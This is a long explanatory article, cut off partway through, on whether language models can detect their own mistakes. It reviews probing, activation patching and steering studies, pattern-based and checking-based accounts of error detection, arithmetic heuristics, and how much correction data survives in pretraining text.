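# Can language models detect their own mistakes? Human correction data, learned checking and internal error signals

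## What it means for a model to detect its own mistake

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. It detects an error when it signals that a statement or an answer is wrong. For example, a model might write "5 + 8 = 16" and then, when the user asks it to check the sum, reply that the sum is wrong. Nobody has given it the right answer in between, and the program has not changed. How can it reject a number that it had just ranked above every other?

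The model may be predicting what human correctors would flag in similar text (the pattern account), or it may be testing the sum against a rule or an answer it computes itself (the checking account). Choosing between these explanations requires first settling what counts as detecting a mistake and what the tools for looking inside a model can show.

### How a model comes to write "16" and then reject it

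Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the main stage of training, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in the text. They do this whether the text is true or false. A model learns to put "13" after "5 + 8 =" because people usually write it there.

To produce text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If "16" gets 0.40 and "13" gets 0.35 (treating each number as one token), the model adds "16" to the text and predicts the next token.

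Under greedy decoding, the chosen answer is by definition the most probable one. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the model had no measure of quality except that ranking, it could never conclude that another answer was better. But the size of the probability can still signal a possible error, as when the top answer has a probability of only 0.40. In the paper's experiment, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, and the probabilities of the answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the confidence the model stated in words.

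The way out lies in how the network processes text. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token and each layer the model holds a vector of numbers, the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the work of one layer as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, it is:

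*state after the layer = state before it + what attention adds + what the feed-forward network adds*

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The feed-forward network transforms the information already at each position and often retrieves stored facts. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 5,376 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

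In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model had to work out what should follow "5 + 8 =" without "16" as an input. Once "16" is in the text, every later token can draw on both the question and the answer. A request to check the sum therefore triggers a different computation on a different input, and its result can disagree with the first. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to recall and recognition in human memory, where someone who cannot recall a name may still know that a suggested name is wrong.

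Language models can sometimes reject wrong answers that they gave themselves. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built question sets on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with further false claims. In a separate check, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. It is harder to say what a model computes when it rejects its own answer.

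### Forecasting, detecting, locating and correcting

The word "self-correction" covers several abilities, and a model can have some without the others. Li (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Forecasting an error, which comes before detecting it, is a useful addition.

Forecasting means predicting failure before any error exists. For example, when a model has read "5 + 8 =" but written nothing, its hidden states might already indicate that it will probably get the answer wrong. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) made such forecasts for mathematics and programming problems in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) made them for factual questions in *No Answer Needed*, and their forecasts outperformed the models' stated confidence. Neither result is error detection, because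 a model could predict failure without being able to identify its wrong answers, just as a student who knows she is bad at long division can predict a poor mark without knowing which of her answers are wrong.

Detecting the error means signalling that "16" is wrong, which does not require knowing that the answer is 13. An odd number plus an even number is odd, and 16 is even, so it cannot be the answer.

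When an answer has several steps, it matters whether a model can locate the mistake. Suppose the model writes that Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more, that 5 + 8 = 16, and that after giving away 3 she has 13 left. The final answer is wrong because of the addition; the subtraction is correct. A model that knew the answer should be 10 could reject the solution and still blame the wrong step. A model can also cite the right sentence without being able to tell faulty text from correct text. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) had 15 models judge pairs of medical notes and found that their most common failure was a bias towards reporting an error. On one test set, in about 70% of the pairs affected by this bias, the models had cited the faulty sentence in the note that contained the error.

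Correcting the mistake means writing 13. A model can do this by solving the problem again, without having detected the mistake. Li's figures suggest that this happens. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and repaired 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 10% but repaired 29%. These are old models, and the detection test counted only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. The gap between 82% and 10% may reflect how readily each model says "incorrect" as much as how well it detects mistakes.

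A fair measure of detection needs both the share of wrong answers that the model flags and the share of right answers that it leaves alone. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, report both for eight open models judging their own work on six sets of problems. Pooled over all the checks, the models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and left 74.9% of right ones alone. Samanta and colleagues also measured what good location is worth. When a model restarted from a point before its first error, it reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as when the error was still in the text it continued from. (Three Claude models, voting, decided where the first error was, so the figure depends on their judgement.)

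They conclude that detection is the bottleneck for models working without outside help. Older work supports this. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models of that time struggled to find logical mistakes but could often repair one when told where it was. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, a Communications of the ACM article, Ryo Kamoi, who surveyed the field with colleagues at Penn State, also calls detection the bottleneck.

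That conclusion probably holds better for reasoning than for facts. A model that has rejected "16" can redo the addition, but if it rejects its answer to a trivia question, it may not know the right one. When Gemma 3 27B changed a wrong trivia answer, the new answer was right only about a third of the time.

### Own errors, injected errors and admissions

In *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), the experimenters inserted the sum "5 + 8 = 16" into a finished solution and had four small models judge whether the solution was valid. All four could do the sum themselves without fail. A mistake that experimenters place in the text is an injected error, even when they present the text as the model's own. An own error is one that the model produced in its normal generation; papers often call it "on-policy".

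With injected errors, the experimenter knows exactly where the fault is and can make thousands of pairs of texts that differ in a single number. But injected errors are likely to be easier to catch than a model's own. A model's own error is an answer it ranked first, and whatever gap in its knowledge produced the error is probably still there when it checks. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on wrong answers that another model had written. On a sensitivity score where 0 means no ability to tell right from wrong, Gemma scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 when the other model's answers were plausible and 5.08 when they were absurd. The prompt also changed from "your answer" to "the candidate's answer", which may account for some of the difference. Still, a high score on injected errors is weak evidence that a model can detect its own.

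A model can signal a mistake in its text, by writing that its answer is wrong, or internally, through a difference in hidden states between right and wrong answers. The internal signal need not reach the text. When asked to verify its wrong trivia answers, Gemma endorsed 68% of them. Yet its hidden states just after the answer, before the request to verify, already indicated which errors it would flag, and did so better than its stated confidence. A model can also admit a mistake without any internal signal. For example, one that has learned to apologise when challenged may apologise for a correct sum. Writing "I made a mistake" is evidence of detection only if the model does so less often after right answers than after wrong ones.

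### Reading hidden states: probes and AUROC

To find an internal signal, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on answers they have already marked right or wrong, then test the probe on new answers.

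The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random error above a random correct case. The invented example below uses five sums, and a higher score means "more likely wrong".

| Sum | Status | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 16 | wrong | 0.9 |
| 9 + 4 = 13 | right | 0.6 |
| 7 + 6 = 12 | wrong | 0.4 |
| 6 + 6 = 12 | right | 0.3 |
| 8 + 2 = 10 | right | 0.1 |

Pairing each of the two wrong sums with each of the three right ones gives six pairs. The wrong sum that scored 0.9 is above all three right sums. The wrong sum that scored 0.4 is above two of them and below the one that scored 0.6. The probe therefore scores the wrong sum higher in five of the six pairs, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For comparison, the best mathematics forecast by Lugoloobi and colleagues for a model using greedy decoding reached 0.84.

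AUROC does not depend on the cutoff used to flag answers. With a cutoff of 0.5, this probe catches one error, misses the other and raises one false alarm. AUROC also does not depend on how rare errors are, although their rarity matters a great deal in practice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Its AUROC could be above 0.9, but it would flag 95 right answers along with 40 wrong ones.

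A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about errors. That information may be something as simple as the length of the answer, so careful studies run controls. Kumaran and colleagues gave a classifier only the words and lengths of the questions and answers, and it predicted the model's verdicts barely better than chance. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the probe on random labels, to see how much of its success comes from its own flexibility.

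Controls of this sort cannot show that the model uses the information, because a hidden state may retain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Kumaran and colleagues found an example. A probe could predict the model's verdict from activity at some positions after the answer, but restoring that activity did not help a model that had lost access to its answer.

### Changing hidden states: patching and steering

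Testing whether the model uses a signal requires interfering with that signal. Activation patching copies hidden activity from one run of the model into another. Bertolazzi and colleagues describe the method in three runs. In the first, the model receives the solution with "5 + 8 = 16" and outputs "invalid", and the experimenter saves the activity at one place in the network. In the second, it receives the same solution with 13 instead of 16 and outputs "valid". The third run repeats the second, except that the experimenter overwrites the activity at that place with the saved copy. If the answer moves towards "invalid", the activity there influences the verdict.

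What activation patching tests depends on the direction of copying. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying good activity into a spoiled run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying spoiled activity into a good run tests whether the good activity was necessary. A component can pass one test and fail the other. The simplest case is when the network holds the same information in two places, so removing one copy changes nothing. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn against the common inference that a component is the mechanism because it is enough to change the verdict.

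Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead of copying activity. A common recipe takes the average hidden state over wrong answers, subtracts the average over right answers, and adds some multiple of the difference while the model runs. If the model then rejects more answers, that direction affects its verdicts, but the effect may be crude. A vector that makes the model reject every sum, including correct ones such as 5 + 8 = 13, has not made it better at detecting errors, so a steering result means little without a test on correct answers. Barez and colleagues add that a vector may disturb several things at once, and that one that works on one task may fail on another. Joshi and colleagues hold that successful steering shows that a direction can be used to change the model's behaviour, but not that the model itself relies on that direction.

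Papers can easily blur this distinction. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Some papers described patching results with words such as "encodes", and others described probe results with verbs that suggest a causal role.

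## Two explanations of error detection and the tests that separate them

Probes and patching can help decide between the pattern account and the checking account only where the two predict different results. They do so less often than one might expect, because both accounts start from a model trained to continue text. When the text contains "5 + 8 = 16" and a request to check it, a good continuation is the reply a competent person would give, and redoing the sum is one way to produce it. So on both accounts, it is true that the model "only predicts" what a human would write. The accounts differ on what the model computes before it answers and which part of the training text it learned this from.

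### The pattern account

People often correct each other in writing, as when teachers mark homework, programmers comment on each other's code, or forum users point out arithmetic mistakes. A model trained on such text can learn what sort of statement draws a correction. According to the pattern account, the model's error detection consists of this knowledge.

A model could flag "5 + 8 = 16" even if that exact error never appeared in its training data. Networks respond in similar ways to similar inputs, so corrections of "5 + 8 = 14" and "6 + 8 = 15" could be enough for the model to flag a new wrong sum without doing any addition. The same goes for a treaty dated a century too early, or a loop that runs one time too many. In this form, the account covers new errors that resemble ones people have already flagged. It also gives a simple explanation of false admissions, since in human writing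 an apology often follows an accusation of error.

### The checking account

According to the checking explanation, the model compares a statement with a standard and signals a mismatch. The standard can be an answer the model works out or a rule that every right answer obeys, such as a rule about whether a sum is odd or even. The model can learn either without text about mistakes. It can learn addition from correct sums, and corrections add at most the habit of comparing and the words for reporting the result.

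*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that the standard can come from correct text alone. The researchers used a program to generate school-style mathematics problems and trained models only on correct solutions. Each step of a solution defines one quantity, and the most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the others it depends on. A probe read the hidden state just after the model had named a quantity and predicted with 99% accuracy whether that quantity was ready to compute. Where the model made mistakes, the probe correctly classified about 60% of the quantities as not ready.

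These models had seen no corrections in that training, so they cannot have learned the signal from human correctors. But the signal is much weaker at the model's own mistakes, which are the cases that matter. The signal may also be a by-product of planning, since solving the problem requires the model to track which quantities are ready.

### The economy argument

The checking explanation can be supported without looking inside a model. Human corrections are too few to cover every possible error, and a general rule takes less space to store than a list of flagged cases. A model that already knows a subject also needs to learn little more to apply that knowledge to a finished statement.

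One reason for the scarcity, according to Ye and colleagues, is that writers delete the mistakes they notice, so finished text seldom contains an error followed immediately by its correction. Corrections by other people survive in places such as forum replies. Two-digit addition illustrates how many corrections a catalogue would need.

The 90 numbers from 10 to 99 form 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs. Their sums run from 20 to 198, which makes 179 possible values. Combining every pair with every value gives 8,100 × 179 = 1,449,900 statements such as "47 + 38 = 75", of which only 8,100 are true. A million different corrections of two-digit sums would still leave almost a third of the false statements uncovered.

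The schoolbook rule for addition covers all these statements. You add the units, write down the last digit of the result, carry 1 if the result is 10 or more, then add the tens and the carry. For 47 + 38, the units give 15, so you write 5 and carry 1, and the tens give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The sum is 85, and forgetting the carry gives 75. The rule requires only the 100 sums of two single digits and an instruction about carrying. With one more column, it also covers the roughly 1.46 billion statements with three-digit numbers.

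These numbers make the argument look stronger than it is, because a model can reject false sums without a list of them. A table of the 8,100 true sums (4,095 if the order of the two numbers does not matter) is enough, since the model can look up the correct answer, 85, and compare it with the stated 75. A model that did this would already be checking, but with a memorised answer instead of a computed one. The example is therefore strong evidence against a literal catalogue of flagged errors, but much weaker evidence against a pattern account based on similarity, which needs no catalogue.

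Many facts follow no rule that a model could learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects the person to the date. A model can reject the wrong dates only if it has stored the right one. The economy argument is strongest in arithmetic, grammar and code, where a few rules settle many cases.

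The claim that checking costs little extra has direct support. Ye and colleagues took a model that had trained only on correct solutions, adjusted a small number of its parameters, and obtained a detector of wrong steps with over 99% accuracy. So small an adjustment could hardly have taught the subject afresh, and most of what the detector needed must already have been in the model. (That is an overall figure, and the model's own rare mistakes may barely affect it.)

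### When a table and a rule both fit the training data

The economy argument assumes that training finds a short solution, but nothing in training searches for the shortest one. Researchers have studied this with modular addition, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed limit like the hours on a clock. With a limit of 113, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. A full table of such sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, while the rule is a single operation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the table and the rule can both fit the training examples perfectly, but only the rule gives right answers for pairs the network has never seen.

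*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes how small transformers get from one to the other. They first memorise the training examples. A mechanism for the general rule then forms alongside the memorised answers, and when those answers fade, accuracy on new pairs suddenly jumps. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". It happened only when training rewarded simple, general functions, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The usual way to do that is weight decay, a penalty on large parameters:

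*total loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (size of the parameters)²*

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, derive the economy argument from this formula. If two mechanisms give the same answers with the same confidence, the one that needs smaller parameters has a smaller penalty, and training shifts towards it. Memorising needs larger parameters with each new example, but the rule does not, so the rule has the smaller penalty only above a critical number of examples. Varma and colleagues predicted and confirmed two consequences. A network that had learned the rule went back to memorising when they continued its training on fewer examples than the critical number. Near that number, a network could settle on a mixture of the rule and memorising, with 83% accuracy on new pairs in one run.

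This result could support either explanation of error detection, depending on where the model learns arithmetic. If corrections were its only source, their scarcity would favour memorising the flagged cases, because a few cases are easy to memorise. Scarcity supports the explanation that the model learns to check sums only if it learns the rule from the far more numerous correct ones. The theory also concerns small networks trained repeatedly on a single task, which is very different from training a language model on web text.

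Language models seem to do arithmetic by combining many simple heuristics rather than by using a table or a neat rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found this "bag of heuristics" in four models, the largest of them Llama 3 70B. Individual neurons (single units of the feed-forward network) respond to simple patterns in the numbers. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other features, such as whether the first number is even. Each neuron adds a little to the scores, and the right answer, 158, gets the highest total.

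In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough for correct arithmetic, and 91% of these matched a heuristic that the researchers could describe. In Pythia 6.9B, another of the models, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Pythia's heuristics built up gradually during training, with no sign of a sudden switch from memorization to a rule. When Llama got a sum wrong, the relevant heuristics were present, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly too weak. A check that relied on the same neurons would have the same weakness.

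This evidence doesn't rule out column-and-carry addition in other models. The four models read a number such as 226 as one token, so their input has no separate digits to add column by column. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### Partial checks

A model that produces sums with a collection of rough rules may check them in the same way. In the two-digit example, testing only whether the sum should be odd or even rejects half of the false statements, and comparing only the last digit rejects about 90%. But "47 + 38 = 75" passes both tests, since 75 and the correct answer, 85, are both odd and both end in 5. A checker that relied on these tests would do very well on random errors but miss every forgotten carry. Small language models do make carrying errors, which *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language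 Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) lists among their typical faults in multiplication.

The checks that models actually use can be even shallower. The small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied could do every sum, but they relied heavily on comparing the numbers in the text with each other, so they had great difficulty detecting a wrong number that appeared twice.

The two accounts are therefore better seen as the ends of a range, from recognising that a statement resembles those that people flag to working out the full answer and comparing it with the statement. In between are rules that catch some errors and miss others. Such rules are closer to checking because they depend on what is true of numbers, regardless of what people tend to notice. A single model may also combine methods. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026)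 allows that one model may use both heuristics and exact computation in a related task, deciding which of two quantities is larger.

### Why a model can reject what it has just written

A model may be able to check an answer but fail to produce the right one, often because checking is easier. For example, finding a number's factors takes much more work than multiplying two proposed factors to check them. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and supported this with "13 × 745 = 9677", though the product is 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, it answered no. The two models in the study gave a yes or no in the first token more than 95% of the time, before any working, and testing whether a number is prime takes more steps than a transformer can carry out for one token. When the models were prompted to reason first, their error rate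 on the prime numbers fell to 10% or less.

Longer solutions have the same asymmetry. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a solution as a chain of deductions, where a writer has to find a chain that reaches the answer but a checker only has to decide whether each deduction is valid. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. On nearly all the problems, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Accepting every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones in their own solutions, though this is a low standard for error detection.

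Kalai and colleagues prove a general version. Their proof turns any language model into a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They test this judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Leaving out two terms that are usually small, they show that:

*share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges*

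A model whose output is wrong 10% of the time would then misjudge at most about 5% of the test statements. The errors in the test are random, however, and a model tends to give its own mistakes a high probability, so this judge would accept many of those mistakes. The theorem shows that telling valid statements from errors is easier than writing valid ones, but the probability this judge uses, the model's first-order confidence, cannot by itself overturn the model's first choice.

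Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Wu and colleagues contrast Sudoku, where anyone can see whether a move breaks the rules, with a step of long multiplication, where checking the result takes about as much work as getting it. Two-digit addition is like the multiplication step, unless a shortcut such as the odd-or-even test catches the error.

A finished answer also gives the model something definite to examine. Ye and colleagues suggest that before their model names the next quantity, it must consider every candidate and may wrongly treat one as ready. Once it has written the name, it can focus on that quantity alone and more easily detect what is missing. Some faults in a longer answer exist only once it is complete, such as a last line that contradicts the second.

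Facts need a different explanation, since a model cannot work out a name or a date step by step. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using only correct statements of them. The models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it. At some stages they did this well above chance while producing almost no right answers, so they cannot have been comparing the statement with an answer of their own. GPT 5.4, a commercial model, showed the same gap when tested on the scores of basketball games from 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones.

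Next, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences so that each fact had a new answer. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A model that compared statements with its own current answer would have rejected the old one. For facts, verification looks more like recognising a familiar pairing, which neither explanation fully fits. No human had corrected errors about these invented facts, although the models may have learned from ordinary pretraining how to answer "is this true?" in general. Correction data could still help, because nothing about a formerly correct answer shows that it is wrong until some text marks it as out of date.

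### What each account predicts

Some of the obvious tests separate the two accounts poorly. Both accounts predict, for different reasons, that a model will miss more of its own errors than of injected ones. Wu and colleagues tried to remove one of those reasons by designing injected errors to match the models' own. For a small Gemma model doing multiplication, 99% of its own errors had exact matches among 10,000 injected samples. After training on injected errors, the model flagged 83% of them but only 20% of its own. This is a problem for the pattern account, because the model missed most of its own errors even though they resembled ones it had learned to flag. But a model that had learned to check each step should not have done so much worse on its own errors either, unless whatever caused the error also interfered with the check.

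Correct but unusual text is a better test if the model can check it. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini rejected nearly all the correct sentences of an invented language, and GPT-4o rejected about 40%. The models may have rejected the sentences because they were unfamiliar, or because the models never worked out the language's rules. In real languages, models tend to accept sentences instead. *M-GATE* (2026) tested 53 models on sentences, half of which contained a grammatical error. The models flagged only 45% of the sentences and missed errors more often than they rejected correct text. More than half of the models did no better than chance, so accepting a sentence doesn't show that they checked it. A correct sum in an odd format would be a cleaner test, because experimenters can confirm beforehand that the model can do the sum.

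The most direct test is to disable the model's own computation, and recent work makes this more practical. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found in three Llama 3 models that a shared core of neurons handles the same arithmetic whether it is written in symbols, as a word problem or in Python code. An experimenter could therefore use plain sums to identify these neurons, then switch them off while the model judges someone's worked solution. If the model still rejects "5 + 8 = 16" and accepts "5 + 8 = 13", its verdict does not depend on the answer those neurons compute.

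The predictions below are for the two ends of the range, and a partial check would give mixed results.

| Test | Pattern account | Checking account |
|---|---|---|
| Error types nobody has corrected | Detection gets worse as the errors become less like those people flag | Detection holds up wherever the model knows the rule or can compute the answer |
| Two matching wrong numbers ("5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples") | The model often misses the error, because the numbers agree and nothing looks out of place | The model catches the error if it can do the sum; a check that only compares the written numbers misses it |
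| Own versus injected errors | The gap closes when both sets of errors look equally like ones people flag | The gap closes when the model is equally able to do the steps in which the errors occur |
| Correct but unusual text | False alarms rise when correct text looks like a typical mistake | The model accepts the text if it can verify it, however odd it looks |
| A changed author (the same sum from a pupil or a textbook) | The verdict shifts towards what people usually flag in that author's work | The internal verdict stays the same, though politeness may change what the model writes |
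| Removal of correction data from training | Detection largely disappears | An internal signal remains, though the model may not report it in words |
| Disabling the model's own computation of the answer | Detection continues much as before | Detection fails along with the computation, except where a separate rule catches the error |

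## Corrections in human text and the growth of error detection in pretraining

If models learned to detect errors from human correctors, their training text must contain many corrections. People write huge numbers of them, but many reach a model without the original mistake, or without any sign of what was wrong.

### Where corrections survive

Wikipedia's public revision histories preserve each page's wording before and after every edit, as *Corpora Generation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019) explains. *Weakly Supervised Grammatical Error Correction using Iterative Decoding* (2018) extracted 170 million sentences from these histories. Most of the edits don't fix grammar, and many don't correct anything. About 13% of the edits in *WikiAtomicEdits* (2018), a collection in eight languages, are spam. Editors can leave a comment saying what they changed and why, but *PEER* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu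 and colleagues, 2022) found many of these comments too noisy to serve as explanations. News sites also revise their articles, and *NewsEdits* (2021) contains 72 million small edits to them.

Programmers leave a better record of their corrections in commits, which are saved changes to a program with messages describing them. A commit can include the mistake, a statement of what was wrong, and the repair. In an example from *CommitBART* (2022), the message is "Bugfix: Pass threshold to binarizer", the old line ends in "copy=False)" and the new one ends in "copy=False, threshold=threshold)".

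Developers of code models deliberately include commits in pretraining data. The data for *Seed-Coder* (2025) contained 74 million commits, about 100 billion tokens. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) included 3.7 million pull requests, which are proposed changes with the reviewers' discussion.

The order of a commit's parts affects what a model can learn from it. In the format used for *StarCoder* (2023), the old code comes first, then the message, then the new code. To predict the word "Bugfix", the model has to detect some sign of a fault in the code it has just read. In Seed-Coder's format, the model receives the message and the old code and has to predict the change, so it is trained to repair a fault that someone else has already detected. Neither format includes code that a programmer checked and left unchanged, and many commits add features instead of fixing bugs.

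Corpora for grammar correction, which pair faulty sentences with corrected ones, are much smaller. Lang-8, the largest public one in 2018, had 1.9 million sentences. Marked student work is scarcer still. *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (2020) lists a corpus of student essays in which annotators marked the errors in a sample of only 100.

| Kind of text | Mistake present? | Repair present? | Does anyone say what was wrong? |
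|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and news revision histories | Yes, in the earlier version | Yes, among many edits that fix nothing | Sometimes, in an editor's comment |
| Code commits | Yes, in the old code | Yes, in the new code | Often, in the message |
| Code reviews | Yes | Usually, if the programmer acts on the comment | Yes |
| Grammar-correction corpora | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, with a label for the type of error |
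| Replies to wrong posts | Yes, if the post is still there or the reply quotes it | Sometimes | Usually |
| Marked student work | Yes | Sometimes; a cross in the margin repairs nothing | Sometimes |
| Finished articles and books | Only if nobody noticed it | Yes, but nothing marks it as a repair | No |

### What finished text leaves out

The last row of the table covers a large share of models' training text. Developers get most of this text from web crawls, which copy each page as it is that day. Schick and colleagues point out that edit histories are hard to obtain this way, so models train on "only the final result". If a Wikipedia editor corrected a date last year, this year's crawl contains only the right date. An older crawl may contain the wrong date, but in a separate document with nothing to mark it as wrong.

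Mistakes that writers delete while drafting are also lost. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) trained a model to move back, insert and delete as people do, using artificial writing histories instead of recorded keystrokes. Ye and colleagues also used a program to generate mistakes and corrections, and they recommend adding such text to pretraining.

The surviving corrections are therefore a skewed sample. Most of them probably come from one person correcting another, so the training data contains few examples of writers rejecting a statement they made a moment earlier. Mistakes that nobody noticed stay in the text as ordinary statements.

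Collections of corrections, by contrast, make errors look more common than they are. *Corpora Generation for Grammatical Error Correction* extracted pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and discarded 99% of the identical pairs. Those that remained made up 3.8% of the data, so about four in five pairs must have been identical before the filtering. The filtered data is useful for practising corrections, but a model trained on it would learn that nearly every sentence needs a change. *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* similarly warns that test sentences chosen because a Wikipedia editor changed them do not represent full-length articles.

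### Counting checks in pretraining text

The most direct count comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web text, and used a language model to count behaviours including verification (systematically checking a result) and backtracking (abandoning an approach after finding an error). Both were infrequent, even in text chosen for its mathematics.

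The count is an inexact measure of correction data because it also includes checks of results that were already correct. Even an infrequent behaviour can have many examples in a large corpus. If it appeared in one document in a thousand, a billion documents would include a million with that behaviour.

Small amounts of such text can have a large effect. Gandhi and colleagues built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each from OpenWebMath, one rich in these behaviours and one with almost none, and continued the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B on each. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train both versions on a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The version trained on the richer text did about as well as Qwen-2.5-3B, a model that already checked and backtracked and that reached about 60% after the same reinforcement learning. The other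 version improved little.

In a related experiment, worked examples with wrong answers prepared a model for reinforcement learning as well as correct ones did, provided that they contained the right behaviours. This suggests that the model learned a habit of checking from the examples and learned which answers were right from another source, which fits the explanation based on checking. But the experiment measured success at the puzzle, and the reinforcement learning rewarded right answers, so it could have taught the model much of what the examples didn't.

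### Tracing checks to particular documents

No published study appears to have traced a model's error detection to particular training documents. In the closest work, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied how the first words of a response affect the rest. When they made Olmo-3-7B, a model with public training data, begin its answers to mathematics problems with "Okay", 97% of the answers contained checking phrases such as "let me double-check", compared with 5% when the answers began with "To".

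"Okay" also opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (worked solutions generated by other models) in a late stage of Olmo's pretraining. To test whether such associations matter, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that stage and retrained the model. When responses began with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text.

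This experiment shows that training text can determine which word triggers careful reasoning. It doesn't show whether the model's checks catch mistakes, since a model can write "let me double-check" after a correct answer too. The result also makes it harder to attribute a recent model's checking phrases to human corrections, because the model may have learned them from text that other models wrote.

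Influence functions estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular output. Wang and colleagues cite work by Laura Ruis and others, who used this approach to link mathematical reasoning to documents that demonstrate relevant solution methods. Researchers could use it in the same way to trace which documents contribute most when a model rejects "5 + 8 = 16". Finding mostly corrections of wrong sums would support the pattern account, while finding mostly ordinary correct sums would support the checking account.

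Estimates of influence can be wrong, however, and checking them means retraining the model with different data. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applied influence functions to grammar, the retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). The amount of computing required may be one reason nobody has done this for error detection.

### Forty checkpoints of OLMo-2

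Another approach is to track how error detection develops during pretraining. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open model OLMo-2. The checkpoints came in three sizes (7, 13 and 32 billion parameters) and had been trained on 38 billion to 6 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. None had gone through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

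The six datasets covered logic and language puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), two tasks about short Python programs, trivia questions, and the original and cleaned-up versions of a set of school mathematics problems. In the test on others' errors, each question came with misleading material that led to a wrong answer. For the mathematics problems, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V3, put an error into a correct solution, for example by changing a starting quantity or leaving out the first calculation. For the trivia questions, they supplied a similar passage that didn't contain the answer. They then added the word "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue.

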